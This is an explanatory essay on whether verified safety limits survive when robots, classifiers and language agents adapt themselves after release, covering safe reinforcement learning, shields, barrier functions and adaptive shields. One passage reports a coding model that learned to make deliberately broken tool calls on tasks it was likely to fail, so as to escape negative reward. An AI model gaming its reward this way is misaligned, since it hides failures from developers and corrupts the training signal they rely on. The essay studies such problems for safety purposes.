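# Which safety properties survive on-site adaptation after offline training

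## Training beforehand and adapting on site

On-site adaptation is any lasting or temporary change that an AI system makes to itself during operation, based on what it encounters. For example, a robot arm may update the neural network that controls it after a week of dropped parcels, and a customer service program may keep notes on past conversations and consult them in later ones. Developers normally train and test such systems before release, so their tests cover the version they released. Once the system changes itself, some of the limits on behaviour that the developers confirmed will still hold, and others may not. Telling them apart requires some terms from robotics and control and others from language models.

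### Policies, rewards and costs

Robots and other controllers often learn by reinforcement learning, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, presents as learning to act through interaction. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, today usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

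$$G = \sum_{n \ge 1} \gamma^{n-1} r_n$$

Here r_n is the reward that arrives n steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. Bista's running example is a drone that relays phone signals. Hovering over a crowd earns reward now, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may earn a higher return.

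When a single reward number covers both performance and safety, good results can offset bad ones. Bista's drone gains points for service and loses points for collisions and broken constraints, so if the penalties are too small, the policy may collide or break constraints to gain more service points. Safe reinforcement learning therefore often records violations in a separate number, called the cost. A designer can then limit the cost directly, for example to one collision in ten thousand runs, regardless of how much reward a collision might bring.

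Learning by interaction also requires exploration, meaning actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict. As Bista points out, a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world and a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random. Engineers avoid much of this risk by training offline, before release and away from the place of use, either on recorded data or in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained their robots on recorded data: expert demonstrations, runs of earlier policies, including failed runs, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Offline training covers only what someone recorded or thought to model.

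### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, often many billions of them. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to make a model refuse harmful requests. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. New text in the window can greatly change the model's answers without changing the weights. External memory is a file or database outside the model, from which software copies relevant entries into the window.

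A language model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it act: it calls tools (a web browser, say, or a program that executes code), receives the results and picks the next step. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent by four parts, θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow), where the workflow is the arrangement of steps or of cooperating agents. After each task an update function f turns the current parts, the record of the task τ and the feedback r into the next version:

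$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

After a hundred tasks, the agent has gone through a hundred such updates. Each depended on what the agent happened to encounter, so two identical copies placed in different offices will diverge.

### What can change, and for how long

Across robots, classifiers and language agents, six things commonly change on site.

- Weights. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a central computer retrains the part of the network that generates a robot's movements, while the part that interprets images and instructions stays frozen.
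- Normalisation statistics. Many image networks rescale their internal signals by an average and a spread measured during training. In fog those figures no longer fit, and a classifier can substitute the average and spread of the images now arriving. The trained weights need not change, yet the later layers receive different inputs.
- A model of the physical surroundings. A warehouse robot redraws its map after someone moves the shelves. Its rule for planning a route is the same as before; the route is not.
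- Stored memories. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a robot whose weights are all frozen and whose bank of past experience grows, so that it can retrieve more and better examples to guide its movements.
- Tools. Agents in the style of a framework called Alita write small programs in the course of a task, package them and call them again in later tasks.
- Workflow. AFlow, a method that Shao and colleagues tested, searches through possible workflows written as code and uses feedback from running them to find better ones.

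Text in the context window is lost when the session ends, unless software saves it. Saved memories, tools, workflows and weights last until someone deletes or overwrites them. Some methods for adapting classifiers restore the original network after every input, while others carry each adjustment forward to the next input. A temporary change can do harm while it lasts, but it cannot build up over months.

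### Systems that already learn in operation

The iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, is an everyday example. The US regulator cleared it in May 2023 (Brusco, 2023). According to the maker's guide for clinicians, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (Beta Bionics, 2024), the pump starts from the user's body weight alone and sets a dose every five minutes from sensor readings of blood glucose. It stores 288 baseline doses, one for each five-minute step of the day, and keeps adapting them. It adapts the doses for breakfast, lunch and dinner separately.

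The designers also restricted what the pump may learn from. It does not adapt a meal dose if glucose was more than 80 mg/dl above the target at the start of the meal or four hours later, because the tubing may have failed and the insulin may never have reached the body. When the sensor is offline, a high reading entered by the user can raise the baseline dose for one five-minute step, but the stored doses do not change unless the user enters at least 70 readings in a day. The device therefore makes both temporary and lasting changes, and written rules determine when each is allowed. It also has dose limits that are separate from the learning. An automatic five-minute dose cannot exceed 3 units while the sensor works, and a meal dose cannot exceed 24 units.

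Robot fleets learn much faster. Wang and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea, in four-hour sessions. The robots pooled their experience, and the central computer sent a revised policy to all of them every 50 training steps. The average task score reached 0.95. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) scaled up to 96 robots and used no new human demonstrations after the initial training; operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Robots in this fleet could run different versions of the policy at the same time, so anyone testing its safety would first have to specify which version. Task success is also different from safety, since a robot could pack more phones while gripping each one harder.

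The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that Yandex Music tested on live traffic from smart speakers. The model is continuously retrained on listening events, and the service receives new weights every 10 minutes. The median delay between an event and a model that reflects it is 45 minutes. The component that assigns each track its identifying code stays fixed.

### Two neighbouring cases

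A system can also fail on site without having changed, because the inputs there differ from those in training. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation that distinguishes fixed systems from adapting ones. Let p₀ be the classifier as released, p_k the adapted classifier at time k, and R_k(p) the average error of a classifier p on the data that arrive at time k. A fixed system's error is R_k(p₀), which can rise only because the data have changed. An adapting system's error is R_k(p_k), which may rise because of changes in the data, the classifier or both. Running a saved copy of p₀ on the same data helps to separate these causes.

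Ordinary software updates also resemble on-site adaptation, but the manufacturer retrains the system and releases each new version only after it passes a test. Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, is close to the borderline between the two. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and can release a new version about every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs a set of evaluations to look for significant regressions, meaning things the previous version did properly and the new one does not. Composer is therefore a tested update, but its training data come from live use and its tests have to fit inside five hours.

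### Why anyone accepts the risk

Systems usually adapt on site because nobody can record or simulate everything they will meet. Wang and colleagues list new objects, layouts, user preferences and rare failures that no fixed set of demonstrations covers. For Composer, the user was much harder to simulate than the computer. The correct behavior can also change over time. A person's need for insulin changes with illness, exercise and other medicines, so a pump with fixed doses would become wrong even if the doses were right on the first day.

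Cost is another reason to adapt on site. The robot maker AgiBot put learning robots on an active production line in a pilot with the manufacturer Longcheer, as reported in The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025). The company's announcement, *AgiBot Achieves First Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics*, contrasts conventional automation, which is costly to reconfigure, with robots that learn a new skill within tens of minutes. *Position* (2026) argues that designers give up performance if they fix the policy of a system that keeps receiving feedback in an environment too complex to characterise beforehand. It accepts that evaluation must then become continual as well.

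*Dejavu* argues for keeping weights frozen because online updates easily lead to instability and to collapses that are hard to debug, and because a continuously updated model is "a moving target" whose behaviour depends on its whole training history since release. Cursor's Composer is an example of what can go wrong with online updates. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that they fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The episode did little harm, but it arose from ordinary use and a gap in the reward, without anyone attacking the system or feeding it bad data.

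### Three ways to verify a system

Before release, developers can support a claim about safety with a proof, a statistical test or a benchmark.

A proof shows that no behaviour allowed by a description of the system can break a stated limit. For example, if each of the insulin pump's automatic doses is at most 3 units and there are twelve doses in an hour, then the pump can deliver at most 36 units of automatic insulin in any hour, whatever it has learned. This limit is certain but rather weak, since many adults with the condition use about 36 units in a day. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System Quick Reference Guide* confirms that no further hard limit applies over longer periods. The pump has other protections, such as stopping automatic doses when glucose falls to 60 mg/dl, but the proof neither uses nor covers them.

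The argument also assumes that the hardware delivers the dose the software requests, which has to be checked by measurement. Beta Bionics did this by pumping water onto a scale. It tested 375 half-unit doses from 15 new pumps of the original model. Of these, 253 came within 5% of the requested amount, and none exceeded it by more than 25%.

A statistical test uses measurements like these to draw a conclusion about a failure rate, with a stated chance of error. If a robot completes 300 independent trials without a collision, we can say with 95% confidence that its collision rate under those conditions is below about 1%. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Small samples leave wide margins. The 98.3% success rate in *Learning from Fleet Experience* comes from 120 trials, two of which failed. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible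 with a true failure rate between roughly 0.2% and 6%. The conclusion applies only to the version tested and to conditions like those of the trials, so strictly it does not cover a robot that has since retrained itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method. HarmBench, for instance, gives a language model harmful requests, and a second model judges whether the answers are safe. The score shows how one version of the model did on those items according to that judge. It does not bound how often the model will fail in use, because the items are not a random sample of what users ask. Anyone can test a later version on the same items and compare the scores. Shao and colleagues used HarmBench and several other benchmarks to score models before and after self-training. They note that most earlier work on misuse and misalignment had evaluated only a "static snapshot".

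## What it means for a safety property to survive

A proof, a statistical test or a benchmark score applies to one version of a system under particular conditions. Once the system changes itself at a new site, "is it still safe?" becomes several questions, which can have different answers. A hypothetical robot can illustrate the differences between them.

The robot carries boxes around a warehouse, and its developers have verified that it never exceeds 1.5 m/s within 2 m of a person. It normally drives at 2.5 m/s. A neural network detects people in the camera images, and the robot starts to brake when someone is 3 m away. On the dry concrete floor it loses 2 m/s of speed every second. Slowing from speed v to speed w at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of

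$$x = \frac{v^2 - w^2}{2a}$$

The robot therefore needs (2.5² − 1.5²)/(2 × 2) = 1 m to slow down, which is exactly the distance it has if the person stands still. The verification holds only if the network recognises people at 3 m and the floor and brakes allow a deceleration of 2 m/s².

The owner then moves the robot to a cold store, where both conditions fail. Ice reduces the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², so a robot that brakes at 3 m is still moving at about 2.3 m/s when it is 2 m from the person. Some staff also wear dark padded suits instead of the yellow vests the network learned from, and if the network misses them, the robot does not brake.

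Clothing also interferes with real detectors. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that reflective clothing may make pedestrians invisible to cars' automatic braking (IIHS, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). When the motoring organisation AAA tested such clothing at night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection (AASHTO Journal, *AAA*).

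### Retention, transfer and safety during adaptation

Suppose the robot adapts to the cold store. Retention means the adapted robot would still obey the speed limit in the old warehouse, where the developers verified it. Transfer means it also obeys the limit in the cold store. Safety during adaptation means no version of the robot broke the limit while it was learning there. Any one of these can hold without the other two.

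Retention can hold alone if the robot updates only its map of the shelves. It would still brake in time in the old warehouse, but in the cold store it approaches people too fast on the first day and every day after.

As an example of transfer alone, suppose the robot retrains its detector and its braking. In the first week it speeds past eleven people. From these failures it learns to recognise padded suits and to start braking at 6 m, and it then stays within the limit in the cold store. But the retraining has overwritten what the network had learned about yellow vests, so the robot would now be dangerous in the old warehouse.

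A robot can be safe during adaptation but unsafe afterwards. Suppose technicians cap the motor at 1 m/s for the first month, so that no version of the policy can break the speed limit in that time. The robot earns reward for quick deliveries and never needs to brake for anyone, so its braking behaviour decays. When the technicians remove the cap, the robot drives past people at full speed at both sites. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, warns that frequent corrections by a safety mechanism can conceal an unsafe policy. It recommends logging the actions a policy proposes separately from those the robot carries out.

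Published methods often guarantee only one of the three. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) guarantees retention, meaning that a controller retrained on a second task stays safe on the first, but it does not guarantee safety on the second task. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses safety during learning, which it defines as every executed policy meeting the cost limit.

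Even transfer may not be enough if the limit no longer fits the site. At 1.5 m/s the robot can stop within 0.56 m on dry concrete, but on the ice it needs 2.25 m. A robot that obeys the limit can therefore still hit a person standing 2 m away. To stop in time, it would have to be moving slower than about 1.4 m/s at that distance. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) argues for keeping the high-level goal fixed, such as avoiding collisions, and adjusting the concrete limits to the conditions. That makes sense for the cold store, but it creates a new risk, because a robot that can tighten its limits may also be able to loosen them. Zhou and colleagues would prevent the learner from changing the safety requirements themselves.

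### Hard limits and limits on an average

"Never exceed 1.5 m/s near a person" is a hard limit, and a single violation breaks it. Safe reinforcement learning more often limits an average, for example to one violation per thousand encounters. A policy can meet such a limit even if individual runs go far over it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) distinguishes limits on total cost, which allow a low cost at one step to offset an excess at another, from limits on each step, which do not.

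An average can therefore hide a loss. Suppose the robot used to break the limit in one encounter out of a thousand, whoever the person was. After adapting to the cold store, it breaks the limit in 2% of encounters with people in dark suits and never with anyone else. If one encounter in twenty involves a dark suit, the overall rate is still one in a thousand. An inspector who compares the averages finds no change, although the risk to people in dark suits has risen twentyfold.

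What is averaged also matters. Anisimov and colleagues trained controllers for Frozen Lake, a simple game in which a character must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and then retrained them on a second layout with the holes in different places. Back on the first layout, controllers with no protection against forgetting still chose a safe move in 88% of the positions where some move was dangerous. But only 10% of their trips were safe; one bad choice on the usual route is enough to make almost every trip unsafe.

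A designer can set a stricter limit on the average cost. If costs are never negative and the average total may not exceed zero, violations have probability zero. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a less extreme option for runs of T + 1 steps. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T+1) to the total cost, and each safe step subtracts δ/(T+1), so a run with N unsafe steps has a total cost of N − δ. If the average total is at most zero, the average of N is at most δ, and so is the probability of any unsafe step. With δ = 0.001, at most one run in a thousand contains a violation. This works exactly when later costs count as much as earlier ones. It guarantees much more than a generous cost budget does, but it still averages over everyone the robot meets, so the people in dark suits could bear all of the remaining risk.

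### A formal definition

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine limits on old and new conditions in one definition. They call each set of conditions a task, so the old warehouse is one task and the cold store another. Each task can have its own physics, rewards, costs and cost limits. While the system is learning task τ, it looks for the policy

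$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\pi}^{(\tau)}(s)$$

subject to two conditions. The first protects the reward on earlier tasks:

$$V_{\pi}^{(\kappa)}(s) \ge V_{\pi_\kappa^*}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \kappa \in \mathcal{T}_{\prec}$$

The second limits each kind of cost, on the earlier tasks and on the current one:

$$V_{\pi}^{\mathcal{C}_j,(\kappa)}(s) \le d_j^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for all } \kappa \in \mathcal{T}_{\prec} \cup \{\tau\}, \; j = 1, \dots, m_\kappa$$

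The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the state, for example the robot's position and speed and the positions of people nearby. The conditions apply from every possible state.
- π is any policy, and π\* is the one the system is looking for. "Arg max" picks the policy with the highest value.
- τ is the current task, and 𝒯 with the subscript ≺ is the set of tasks the system has already trained on. κ stands for whichever task a condition is about.
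- V with subscript π and superscript (κ) is the reward that policy π collects on task κ, on average, starting from s. Later rewards count for less.
- π\* with subscript κ is the best policy the system had when it trained on task κ, and ε is how much of that policy's reward it may lose.
- 𝒞 with subscript j is the j-th kind of cost, such as speeding near people or dropping boxes, and task κ has m of these, written with the subscript κ. V with 𝒞 in its superscript is the average total of that cost, again with later costs counting for less.
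- d is the highest average total allowed for that cost on that task.

The definition requires the robot to do as well as it can in the cold store, lose at most ε of its performance in the old warehouse, and stay within the cost limits in both places. Meeting the cost limits on earlier tasks is retention, and meeting them on the current task is transfer. The definition allows some loss of reward on earlier tasks but no cost above the limit.

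The definition restricts the policy that the system is looking for, but a learner may run many worse policies before finding it, so safety during adaptation needs a separate requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires that J(π_n, f\*) ≤ d for every n, where π_n is the n-th policy that runs, f\* is the true behaviour of the environment, and J is the average total cost.

Coursey and colleagues choose to study limits on averages and leave hard limits as an open problem. In theory, setting every d to zero would turn the definition into a hard limit, but a learner can only estimate an average from a finite number of runs, so it cannot confirm that the average is exactly zero. Coursey and colleagues also assume that changes are abrupt and that the system knows when one happens. This fits a move to a cold store, but not a slow change such as wear.

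### Losing the evidence but keeping the property

An adapted system may still be safe even when nobody can justifiably claim that it is. The claim that a robot keeps its speed limit, for example, rests on a proof or a test, and an update can invalidate that evidence without changing the robot's behaviour.

Anisimov and colleagues observed something close to this in Poisoned Apple, a game in which an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After retraining on a second layout without protection, the agents chose a safe move in only 93% of the dangerous positions on the first layout. Their runs there were all still safe, because their routes never passed through the positions where they would have chosen badly. But it was no longer possible to argue that the agents were safe because they chose safely in every dangerous position, and a different starting point might have led them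 into one where they didn't.

Zhou and colleagues stress that safety evidence does not automatically transfer to a new setting when a robot's abilities do. Old evidence is usable only while its assumptions and statistical bounds hold, so the checks depend on what changed. After a policy update, Zhou and colleagues would measure costs in both the old and current conditions, including during adaptation trials. After a change in the physics, they would check the sensors, motor and brake limits, and controller timing. If only the warehouse robot's map changes and the floor stays the same, its owner can probably keep using the braking measurements.

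Evidence also wears thin when a system updates often. If the chance of a violation in round k is at most δ_k, then the chance of at least one violation in K rounds is at most

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K$$

Suppose the robot retrains every night, and a fresh test each morning supports a limit of 1% on the chance of a violation that day. Together, the tests support a limit of 30% over 30 days and no useful limit over 100 days. The real risk may be far lower, but the owner would need other evidence to show this.

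### "It was only a small update"

An owner who wants to keep the adapted robot running might argue like this:

1. We verified the robot.
2. The update was small.
3. The new data were harmless.
4. So the robot is still safe.

The developers verified the released version of the robot, on dry concrete, among people in yellow vests. Premise 1 does not cover ice or padded suits. Even if the update had changed nothing, the robot would break the limit in the cold store.

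"Small" in premise 2 usually describes the change in the weights, but safety depends on the robot's actions. Suppose the robot brakes when its network gives at least a 50% probability that a person is ahead. A tiny update could lower that probability from 51% to 49% for someone in a padded suit, and the robot would no longer brake for them. Many small updates can also add up to a large one. An update's small size is a good argument for its safety when someone has worked out how far the weights can move before any dangerous choice appears. Anisimov and colleagues compute a safe region of weights for small grid worlds and keep every update inside it.

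Premise 3 is that the new data contains no examples of the robot speeding near people. Harm can also come from what the data lacks. A month of deliveries through empty aisles contains no bad examples, but it also contains nothing that reinforces the robot's braking behaviour, and training for speed may erode that behaviour. Coursey and colleagues found that violations rose sharply when a robot arm's task changed, even though the safety rule stayed the same.

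The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. To get from 1, 2 and 3 to 4, the owner has to assume that small updates on harmless data never break a verified property, which is the point in dispute. A sound argument that the robot is safe would require that the developers verified every version within a certain range for every site within a certain range, and that this version and this site are within those ranges. An owner can check each of these claims.

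The original argument still has some value, because a small update is a reason to expect similar behaviour. That may be enough for a robot that sorts socks, but it doesn't support a claim that a robot will speed past a person less than once in ten thousand encounters.

### Why freezing the robot is not always safe

Forbidding updates does not guarantee that a verified property survives, because the hardware can still change. Suppose the same robot runs frozen software for two years in the warehouse where its developers verified it, with the same floor and the same yellow vests. Its brakes wear, and its deceleration falls from 2 to 1 m/s². It still starts to brake at 3 m, so it reaches the 2 m mark at almost 2.1 m/s, which is over the limit. The old proof is still valid, but it covers only brakes that achieve 2 m/s². Reinstalling the verified software would not help because, as Zhou and colleagues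 point out, restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault.

A robot that measures its own deceleration could notice the wear and keep within the limit by starting to brake at 4 m. Whether this works depends on how it uses the measurements. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, analyses a vehicle that approaches a wall with unknown braking efficiency θ and needs a distance of v²/(2θ) to stop from speed v. Each time it brakes fully, it gets one noisy measurement of θ. If it averages the measurements and drives as fast as the average permits, it overshoots half the time, because the average is as likely to be too high as too low. Taking more measurements shortens the overshoots but doesn't make them less frequent.

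The remedy is to subtract a margin from the average. To keep the risk in the next run to 1%, the margin must be at least 2.33σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of the measurement noise and n is the number of measurements. Covering all future runs at once requires a wider margin, which Saligrama proves exists. As measurements accumulate, the margin shrinks and the vehicle approaches the highest safe speed. But the proof assumes that θ never changes. If the brakes keep wearing, old measurements overstate how well they work, so the vehicle would have to discard those measurements or allow for further wear.

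This kind of safe learning works because each cautious stop provides a measurement, and the vehicle can repeat it as often as needed. Saligrama also describes a device that may be healthy or worn and has a fixed heat allowance. Using the device provides evidence about its condition but also uses up the allowance. A controller that must stay safe in either case may never collect enough evidence to show that the device is healthy, and it then has to treat the device permanently as worn.

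Adapting also improved safety in simulations of cruise control. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies with frozen weights while changing the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the car's response to commands. A separate filter corrected unsafe actions. With a fixed filter designed for one set of conditions, the car kept its required distance throughout 74.4% of 2,400 runs. With a filter that adapted to recent prediction errors, it did so in 94.3%. A fixed filter designed for eight combinations of conditions did best, at 99.0%, though all the test conditions were among those eight. Designing for changes in advance can therefore work better than adapting to them, provided the designer foresees them. Although the adaptive filter was safer than the fixed filter designed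 for one set of conditions, it was not better proven, because its online updates do not inherit the formal guarantee of the statistical method behind them.

When a worn brake lets the slide of an industrial press overrun its stopping point, the operator may make braking start earlier in the cycle, according to *Additional References » Appendix I* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Someone must then recalculate the safety distance and move the hand controls to match, and the brake must still stop the slide within its time limit. In effect, the machine adapts, and its operators renew the evidence that it is safe at the same time.

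Adaptation can only work with the braking force that remains. In *Prescribed-Performance Tracking Under Limited and Degraded Actuation*, Dong, Guo and Berger (2026) study controllers whose motors or thrusters gradually lose strength. As these weaken, less control is left to keep the system within a fixed bound. After a complete loss, Dong, Guo and Berger can only calculate how long the system will stay within that bound. For presses, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *§4200. Brakes* requires a monitor that blocks the next stroke once the stopping time or braking distance deteriorates too far.

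## Limits enforced outside the part that learns

Designers of learning robots can leave the policy free to change and put the safety limit in a separate mechanism that checks each action before the motors carry it out. The best-known mechanism of this kind is the shield, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied to reinforcement learning.

### How a shield works

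*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. Every T seconds, its policy chooses between accelerating at a rate A and braking at a rate B. Shielding the train takes four steps, two before release and two in operation.

1. Engineers write a model of the train and its surroundings. It covers only what matters for safety, in this case the position x, the speed v and the effect of each action on them. Passenger comfort and energy use are left out.
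2. They work out the set of states from which the train can stay safe indefinitely. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2B), so these are the states where x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. For more complicated systems, a program starts with all the states that obey the limit and deletes those from which no action is certain to lead to another state in the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out.
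3. In operation, the shield checks whether the proposed action would keep the train in that set. It allows the train to accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

4. If the action fails the check, the shield replaces it with one that passes, which here means braking.

The first three terms of the inequality give the train's position after it has accelerated for one cycle, and the fourth is its braking distance from the new, higher speed. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, A and B are both 1 m/s², and T is one second. Accelerating is safe only if at least 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 m of track remain. With 240 m left, the shield brakes. The train could still stop in 200 m at that point, but after another second of acceleration it would need 220.5 m and have only 219.5 m left.

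### Barrier functions and the Simplex architecture

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes two close relatives of the shield: safety filters for continuous control and the Simplex architecture.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the state that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter allows an action u only if

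$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where α is a positive constant. The system may therefore approach the edge, but only at a rate that shrinks as it gets closer. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after a time t, so it never reaches zero.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and can change speed instantly. If h is the distance to the wall, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 1 per second, the robot can drive at up to 2 m/s when 2 m from the wall and 0.5 m/s when half a metre from it. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces it to the limit. Real robots take time to slow down, so their barrier functions also have to include the braking distance.

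Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to upgrade running control systems safely. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts as an advanced controller, which may be a neural network too complex to verify, and a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified. The verification identifies a recoverable region, the states from which the baseline controller will keep the system within the limit. When the advanced controller is about to take the system out of this region, a switch hands control to the baseline controller.

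Proofs of this kind tend to underestimate the recoverable region, so the baseline controller takes over more often than necessary. In the version by Maderbacher and colleagues, software examines each handover while the system runs. If it can prove that the baseline controller would have recovered from the state ahead, it adds that state to the region, and the switch no longer intervenes there.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) points out that a simple backup policy is much easier to verify than a learned one. Recovery policies and safety layers for robots that are still learning both rely on this difference.

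### Why retraining does not break the guarantee

The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in the safe set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays in it for as long as it runs.

This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it holds even if the policy has retrained, forgotten how to brake or started to choose at random. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, accordingly require their shields to be safe "for every learned controller". This guarantee is stronger than the one provided by the certified regions of weights that Anisimov and colleagues compute, which protect a property only while each update stays inside the region.

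A shield therefore provides both retention and safety during adaptation. It also provides transfer, but only to sites that its model describes correctly.

### What the proof assumes

**The model is right.** Consider a delivery cart that brakes as hard as its tyres can grip the floor. Its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and floor. The designer of its shield assumed a dry floor with μ = 0.7. At 2 m/s the shield therefore allows 0.29 m for stopping. On a wet floor with μ = 0.4, the cart needs 0.51 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s, even though the shield has worked exactly as designed. The designer could have assumed μ = 0.4 everywhere, but then the cart would have to slow to about 1.5 m/s whenever it had only 0.29 m to stop in, even on dry floors.

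The formula also leaves out the time between checks. If the shield checks the cart every tenth of a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 m before the shield reacts. The inequality for the train includes the distance traveled between checks.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a shield's model of the environment becomes wrong. The test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield relied on a model in which the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. This was correct in training, and the submarine never ran out. In the evaluation, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 units, and the submarine ran out in every episode. A cruder, more cautious shield prevented this in only about 1% of episodes.

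A shield depends on accurate sensor readings, though it can allow for small errors. If a distance reading may be 0.1 m too long, the shield can subtract 0.1 m from it. But a margin does not help if the sensor misses an object. The warehouse robot's detector misses people in padded suits, so a shield that relies on it will miss them too.

A shield is properly separate from the learner only if the learner cannot change the shield's program, sensors, model or limits. If the shield relies on a detector that the robot retrains, the update affects the shield too, even if its code is unchanged. Feng and colleagues address a less obvious way for the learner to influence the shield. Their shield relaxes its limits based on measurements, and the learner helps decide which measurements to combine. If the learner could see their values, it could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable.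 The shield therefore hides the values from the learner and does not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

A shield needs a safe action to substitute, but none may exist when two reasonable rules conflict. Georgescu and colleagues describe a mine where the pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield has no safe action, because running the pump breaks one rule and stopping it breaks the other. Corsi and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when two sound shields are combined. In some state, one may allow only a left turn and the other only a right turn. The combined shield must then keep the system out of that state and out of any state that would inevitably lead to it.

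### Shields whose limits adapt

A fixed shield has to allow for the worst conditions its designers expect, which can make the system slow or even useless. Several designs instead adjust the shield on site and come with proofs about the adjusted version.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes an early way to enforce safety limits outside the part that learns. Before release, engineers prepare several models of the world, each with a safety proof. They create these models through verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together, for instance by adding noise to the motors or making a fixed obstacle move in a circle. In operation, the system discards any model that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes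 unsafe if at least one of the original models is accurate.

If the delivery cart had models for friction coefficients (μ) of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, it would at first allow 1.02 m to stop from 2 m/s. One hard stop on a dry floor would rule out the two lower-friction models, and the cart would then allow 0.29 m.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor changed the car's response to commands. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method, and it also earned more reward.

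The proof does not cover a floor that changes later. If someone mops the dry floor, the algorithm has already discarded the model for μ = 0.4, and the next hard stop contradicts the only model left. The published algorithm would then allow every action, because a condition on all remaining models is trivially true when there are none. A working version would need a rule for stopping the cart. It could also restore all the models whenever conditions might have changed, as Fulton and Platzer do in another test, where a car passes through an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian.

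Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with ranges. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command u accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Before release, engineers prove that the shield is safe for any bounds that contain the true values of θ and φ. The train then narrows the bounds by measuring its own acceleration. Suppose it brakes with a command of 1 m/s², and the initial bounds guarantee a deceleration of only 0.4 m/s². From 20 m/s, it must allow 500 m to stop. Once measurements raise the guaranteed deceleration to 0.85 m/s², it must allow only 235 m.

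Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total risk ε in advance, and each new bound uses up some of it. When none is left, the bounds stop changing but remain usable. Feng and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

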